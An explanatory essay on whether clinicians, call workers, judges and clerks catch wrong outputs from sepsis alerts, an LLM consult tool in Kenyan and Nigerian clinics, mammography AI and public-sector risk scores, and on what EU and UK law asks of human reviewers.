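Suppose that death rates are 10% for typical sepsis and 30% for complicated sepsis, regardless of how fast clinicians respond. If 76% of the patients with a prompt response are typical cases, 14.8% of that group will die (0.76 × 10% + 0.24 × 30%). If only 60% of the patients without a prompt response are typical cases, 18% of them will die. Differences between the patients would then explain the whole gap. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but not for everything a clinician notices at the bedside. If clinicians instead respond fastest to the sickest patients, the comparison would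 understate the benefit of a quick response.

Even if quick responses save lives, the comparison doesn't show how many lives TREWS saves, because every patient in it had an alert. Measuring that would require comparing similar patients with and without the system.

Staff can respond quite differently to alerts from another widely used sepsis tool, the Epic Sepsis Model. An independent test found that it detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of its alerts in 2023. Alert fatigue probably contributed, but ignoring most alerts is not necessarily a lapse of judgement if 88% of them are wrong.

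A less obvious fault was that the Epic model also partly detected whether a clinician already suspected sepsis. It reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection. A clinician could therefore mistake an alert that partly reflected their own suspicion for independent confirmation.

Randomised trials of sepsis alerts are still rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies examined care or patient outcomes after hospitals introduced the alerts. One was a randomised trial at a single hospital in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that alerts can speed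 up treatment, but weaker evidence about survival, since some of the patients treated sooner might have recovered anyway.

### Graded warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during the visit. It runs whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication list, and returns one of three colours. Green means no concerns. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. Red means a serious concern and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can then leave their decision unchanged.

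Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician named Njeri who was about to send a child home. After AI Consult checked the record, Njeri instead referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. The child may need surgery.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult, a decision support tool, across nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Physicians reviewed a sample of the records for errors without knowing which group each visit came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had AI Consult. The study's figures imply that about 29% of visits had diagnostic errors with the tool and 35% without it, while about 49% had treatment errors with the tool and 57% without it.

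Penda tracked how clinicians responded to red warnings by counting the visits "left in red", where the AI's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. The AI also ran silently for the clinicians without access, which showed how often their visits would have ended in red.

| | First month | After active training |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, with AI Consult | 35–40% at the start | 20% |
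| Visits left in red, without it | 35–40% at the start | 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% | 13% |

At first, clinicians who saw the warnings left about as many serious concerns unresolved as clinicians who didn't. Penda had already trained them to use the tool, and now began following up. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used AI Consult, managers coached people who seldom acted on it, and each clinician learned how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. Many were surprised by their ranking. Penda also coached clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medication, because warnings then came too late to be useful.

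The training probably helped, but it wasn't the only change. During the first month, Penda found that the AI often responded too slowly on busy days, and cut the average wait to under three seconds. The error reductions in the two periods are also uncertain, so part of the improvement could be due to chance. The left-in-red rate of the worst tenth of clinicians rose again towards the end, so some clinicians seem never to have engaged.

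A fall in the left-in-red rate doesn't necessarily mean that care has improved. The AI reads the revised record to decide whether a warning has been resolved, so a clinician could clear the warning by typing what the AI checks for. A clinician could also be right to leave a warning in red. The reviewing physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, so they disagreed with the AI in about a third.

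| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours carry information, but a third of the visits with a green tick for treatment still had a treatment error. A clinician who takes green to mean that someone has checked the plan and found it sound would make the kind of omission error that automation bias produces.

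OpenAI funded this study and helped analyse it. A later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, to which OpenAI supplied only computing credits and technical advice, was less encouraging. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

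The trial also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, whereas only 7% of the drug alerts in the Seoul emergency department were relevant. Yet clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 red alerts, partly followed it in 573 and didn't follow it in 232.

These totals imply that clinicians rejected between about 16% and 25% of the 918 good alerts outright. They ignored 232 alerts in all, and at most 82 of those were neutral or unsafe, so at least 150 were good. They fully followed at most 21% of the good alerts. Irrelevant alerts can't explain this, though they can for many drug warnings. The experts considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' responses justified, so at least half of the partial responses must have been unjustified too.

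One likely reason is that the trial offered no incentives to use the tool, unlike the active training a few months earlier. The trial also began in the same network of clinics four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult. That would make the tool's benefit look smaller.

### When the advice is wrong

So few of the red alerts were unsafe that the trial provides little evidence on whether clinicians would catch bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* provides more, from an earlier version of AI Consult that clinicians had to request by clicking a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. Of these, 67 appeared in the final record, so clinicians kept out only 42%.

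Clinicians left 62% of the records unchanged, so they were not accepting every recommendation. Good advice often had no effect, while more than half of the harmful advice ended up in the record. This looks worse than random selection, but some of the harmful recommendations may have matched what clinicians had already written. In those cases, the AI failed to correct a mistake but didn't cause it.

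The reviewers also judged that 99% of the AI's guidance agreed with local guidelines, so at least 100 of the harmful recommendations must have come with guidance that followed them. Advice can suit the disease and still be dangerous for the patient, for example if the patient has a second condition, and checking it against a guideline won't reveal the danger.

The number of harmful recommendations found may depend on who reviews the cases. Penda's own staff had checked 100 cases from the early version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of cases contained unsafe advice, as the other reviewers found, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups must have applied different standards, or the tool must have changed between the reviews.

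Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting errors deliberately, as Qazi and colleagues did in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Physicians with training in AI diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to use or ignore. One group's advice contained deliberate errors and the other's did not, so a difference in diagnostic accuracy between the groups shows the effect of the errors.

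The difference in accuracy between physicians given right advice and those given wrong advice combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. Suppose physicians would diagnose 75% of cases correctly alone, 85% with right advice and 70% with wrong advice. The two groups would differ by 15 points, but only five of those would come from wrong advice lowering accuracy. The other ten would be the benefit of right advice. Separating automation bias from that benefit requires a third group that works without AI.

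### Who judges first

Radiologists who judge a scan before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two opinions. If they see the AI's answer first, they may look mainly for evidence that supports it, and they can't easily tell afterwards what they would have concluded alone. Recording the first judgement also lets researchers see when the clinician disagreed with the AI and whether the clinician then changed their judgement.

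Two opinions are most useful if they are independent. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested radiologists on 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Alone, the radiologists missed 16% of the cancers and the AI missed 31%. If their misses were unrelated and a flag from either counted as a detection, together they would miss only about 5% of the cancers (0.16 × 0.31). Some cancers are hard for both to detect, so the real figure would be higher, but it could not exceed 16%.

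Radiologists who read the scans with AI support missed 22% of the cancers. They must have dismissed some that they would have flagged alone, most likely because the AI hadn't marked them as suspicious. But they wrongly flagged only 15% of the scans without cancer, instead of 33%. They became better at telling the two kinds of scan apart, with the separation on the usual signal detection measure rising from about 1.4 to 1.8 standard deviations. They also required more evidence before flagging a scan, which made them miss more cancers.

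The trade-off might be different in ordinary screening. Without AI, the radiologists in the test flagged 59% of scans, compared with 34% for the original screening radiologists, perhaps because cancers were so common in the test. The AI may have partly corrected this excess caution.

The German software shows its "normal" tag before the radiologist judges the scan and its safety-net warning afterwards. Eisemann and colleagues say that delaying the warning limits automation bias, and they acknowledge that showing the tag first may exploit the same bias to reduce needless recalls. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on scans with neither the tag nor a warning.

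Reading tagged scans faster is sensible if they are normal, but a few were from patients with cancer. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists read without AI, they found 25 among the 107,164 scans that the AI would have tagged, or 0.23 per 1,000. The tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. But the numbers of cancers are small, the groups were not randomly assigned, and radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these scans for discussion, which doesn't suggest that those using the AI had stopped looking.

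Making a judgment before seeing the AI's doesn't ensure that people choose well between the two. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this order at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model then commented on the plan, and the workers could revise it. A physician examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

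After seeing the AI's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They followed about a third of its recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The workers also ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't detect significantly more disease.

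The workers had their own view to compare with the AI's, and the researchers had told them that its advice could be flawed. But many of them probably lacked the knowledge to decide between the two. They said the AI had helped them give better care for 95% of patients and reported an error in its advice for 0.5%, though reporting one meant extra paperwork. They also knew that the physician would treat the patient regardless of what they wrote, so they may have taken less care than usual.

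The Nigerian study also gives a reason to be cautious about the results from Kenya. When senior doctors read only the notes for 59 of the patients, the share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans than for the originals. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. The senior doctors may have been better judges of long-term risks such as high blood pressure. But AI advice can make a record look better without making the care much better, and the reviewers who found fewer errors at Penda had only the records.

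The timing of AI advice still matters after a clinician has made a first judgement. Penda originally considered running AI Consult when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check earlier, so clinicians saw the AI's opinion after they had written down their own but before they had told the patient.

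## Whether officials override the wrong risk scores

Public agencies use risk scores to help decide which families to investigate, which defendants to release before trial and which unemployed people to help. An official usually makes the final decision and can override the score. Researchers have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice to see who follows it. Doing the same with reports about real children would be unethical, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused officials to see wrong scores for such reports.

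### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Two statistical models used public records to predict whether the authorities would remove each child from home and whether somebody would report the child again. The worker saw the highest score for any child in the call. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the call also got a "mandatory" label, and a worker who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

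The fault made some database searches return zero, so the tool's scores didn't account for parts of some families' histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They studied 11,802 calls, excluding those that workers had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

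Workers who simply followed the tool would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was. They didn't:

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls with a "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Calls that had the label only because of an error | 57% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, all others | about 30% |

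If declining to investigate counts as rejecting the label, workers rejected 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels. They must therefore have rejected slightly less than 34% of the correct labels, for example 32% if a fifth of all labels were wrong. Workers rejected wrong labels more often than correct ones, but they still followed most of the wrong ones.

Workers handled wrong scores better when the scores were too low. Among calls that should have had the "mandatory" label, they investigated about the same share even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Their response to scores that were too high was less clear, except at the top of the scale. This may be because a worker who sees a troubling history can tell that a low score is wrong, whereas a high score could reflect something the worker has overlooked.

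The workers took the tool into account. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have received a "mandatory" label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls, while the share of all calls investigated stayed at about 45%. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that a score 12 points too low made no difference, but badly wrong scores were uncommon, so there may have been too few to reveal an effect.

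### What the call workers could see

The workers had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's records, which still contained the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped, and ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

Workers could have produced these results without noticing the fault. A worker who read the file and formed their own view would tend to agree with the correct score, because it was based on the same file. Reading the file still works as a check, but here it was tested only on one fairly easy kind of error, where the right facts were available on another screen. The results don't show whether workers can recognise a score that the tool calculated correctly but that is too high or too low for the family.

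The recalculated scores are imperfect too, since some reflect information about the adults in a case that changed after the call, for example when somebody identified a different perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered these changes, the worker's decision to investigate could have raised the "correct" score. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to matter less than the fault.

The investigations give some support to the workers' choices. Among the investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the calls that workers turned away.

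De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study of Maryland courts, in which the errors were made by people calculating the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to go along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences. The errors officials catch may therefore depend on which mistakes they most want to avoid.

### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

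Missing outcomes are a bigger problem in bail decisions. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, that person has no chance to miss a court date or get arrested again, so researchers can't tell from the record whether the judge or the algorithm was right.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated whether judges override the wrong risk scores, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

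Some overrides only show that a judge is stricter or more lenient than the people who designed the algorithm. To exclude this, the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison group is the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The difference is

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested again before their case ends. If ΔM is above zero, the judge picked worse than the algorithm would have.

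Court records show the misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released. They don't show what the rate would have been had the algorithm decided, because judges detained some of the low-scoring people it would have released. Depending on whether all detained defendants are assumed to have behaved well or badly if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, a range too wide to be of much use.

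Angelova and colleagues narrow this range by using the court's rota, which assigns judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. The judges therefore see similar defendants but release different shares of them. As an invented example, suppose that judges who release 80% of a low-scoring group have a misconduct rate of 14% among those released, and judges who release 90% have a rate of 15%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimated rate of 16% if everyone in the group were released. If the algorithm would release this group and detain everyone else, a judge who releases the same share of all defendants but has a misconduct rate of 18% has done two points worse than the algorithm. The researchers repeat this for many score cutoffs, to match each judge's release rate.

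### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than random choice, so their overrides didn't work as a check on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the 2025 journal version.

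The 10% is about six judges, and the estimates are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The result also depends on extending the line correctly, although other ways of extending it gave similar answers. Judges might have had aims besides preventing misconduct, although the law there allowed no others and the result was similar for missed court dates, new arrests and violent offences considered separately.

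The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, at similar risk scores and for similar defendants. A court could not have told the two groups apart from its override log alone.

The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warning signs that court staff had noted, such as a threat to a witness. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

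The bail judges had less information than the call workers in Allegheny. They usually decided from a short written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. An official who has no useful information beyond a reasonably good score can only add random error by overriding it.

The two studies also define a wrong score differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare decisions with the score the tool should have displayed, while Angelova and colleagues compare them with an estimate of what defendants would have done. The call workers could have done well by the first measure and badly by the second, because a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction. So the studies don't contradict each other, since people with access to the underlying facts can partly correct for faulty data without predicting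 better than the algorithm.

### When the advice changes but the risk doesn't

Both datasets are now old, and both tools were fairly simple scoring systems. Several other natural experiments test how officials respond when something other than the person's risk changes.

Bail judges in Kentucky received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Camner McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the decisions changed even when the predictions of risk did not. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on official advice may get less blame if that person commits a crime.

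Elections also seem to affect whether judges follow an algorithm's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, and that their behavior returned to normal soon after. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the increase in agreement didn't mean that judges were using the algorithm better.

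In June 2017, a US immigration risk tool stopped recommending release, which was a harder test of whether officers would override it. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers were only slightly more likely to override them. Supervisors then offset some of those extra overrides by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. If the people arriving were much the same as before, officers who judged each case independently should have overridden the tool far more often. But they may have taken the change as an instruction from above rather than a new estimate of risk.

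### Why Polish clerks seldom said no

In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. An algorithm scored 24 pieces of information, some from registration and the rest from an interview with preset answers. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

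The algorithm was supposed to advise clerks, who would make the final decision, but many clerks treated its answer as final. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, so blind trust can't fully explain why they deferred to it.

Overriding took more effort than agreeing and was more visible. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the software recorded any change of profile and expected the clerk to type a justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also point to the influence of government policy and the way job centres were organised. A later paper on the same system, *How Context Matters*, adds the clerks' professionalism and the technology itself as influences. On this account, training clerks to recognise automation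 bias would have solved only part of the problem.

Clerks could also get around the system without logging an override. Some adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. One interview question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers, so a clerk who knew roughly how the scoring worked might have been able to steer the result by choosing among them. The log would then show the clerk agreeing with a profile they had in effect chosen. A low override rate in such a system is therefore weak evidence that clerks rarely disagreed with the algorithm.

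Poland abolished the profiles in June 2019. Flaszyńska writes in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that profiling had become a routine exercise, and that staff complained the fixed list of help for each profile stopped them from working effectively.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

The human oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act will cover many systems like these, but an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that people must be able to oversee such systems effectively, and lists what the system's provider must enable them to do:

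| What the reviewer must be able to do | What an override log could show |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect malfunctions | Whether reviewers rejected faulty outputs, but only if somebody later works out which ones were faulty |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Almost nothing, since frequent agreement may be correct |
| Interpret the output correctly | A little, if reviewers record their reasons and an expert checks them |
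| Disregard, override or reverse the output | That overriding is possible, if anyone has done it |
| Interrupt the system safely | That the stop function works, if anyone has used it |

For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must also verify each match separately. A log could show that both people signed, but not whether the second checked the match or just copied the first person's answer.

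Most of this list covers what reviewers are able to do, not how well they do it. The Polish clerks could override the algorithm, and some logged overrides would have proved it, but the clerks had good reasons not to override it. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both the AI Act and the EU's general data-protection law give too little attention to the quality of oversight.

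The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a more demanding standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the decisions, and effective if it tangibly improves outcomes. The document isn't a legal interpretation, so its definitions aren't binding. On average, the bail judges' overrides would probably not meet them because they increased misconduct, even though an 18% override rate looks like active review.

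The EDPS also warns that reviewers may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to be right. The UK regulator's advice to log every override with a reason could add to this reluctance. The reasons are useful evidence, but if only overrides need one, agreeing is easier, as it was in Poland. Also asking for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases would make the effort more equal and provide some evidence about the acceptances.

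The UK's legal test for automated decisions now applies to each decision separately. The Data Protection Act's section on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), in an amended version fully in force since February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply this idea inconsistently. An override is fairly good evidence that a person was involved in that decision, but it doesn't show that anyone considered the cases where the official accepted the score. Those are the decisions most likely to have been automated in practice.
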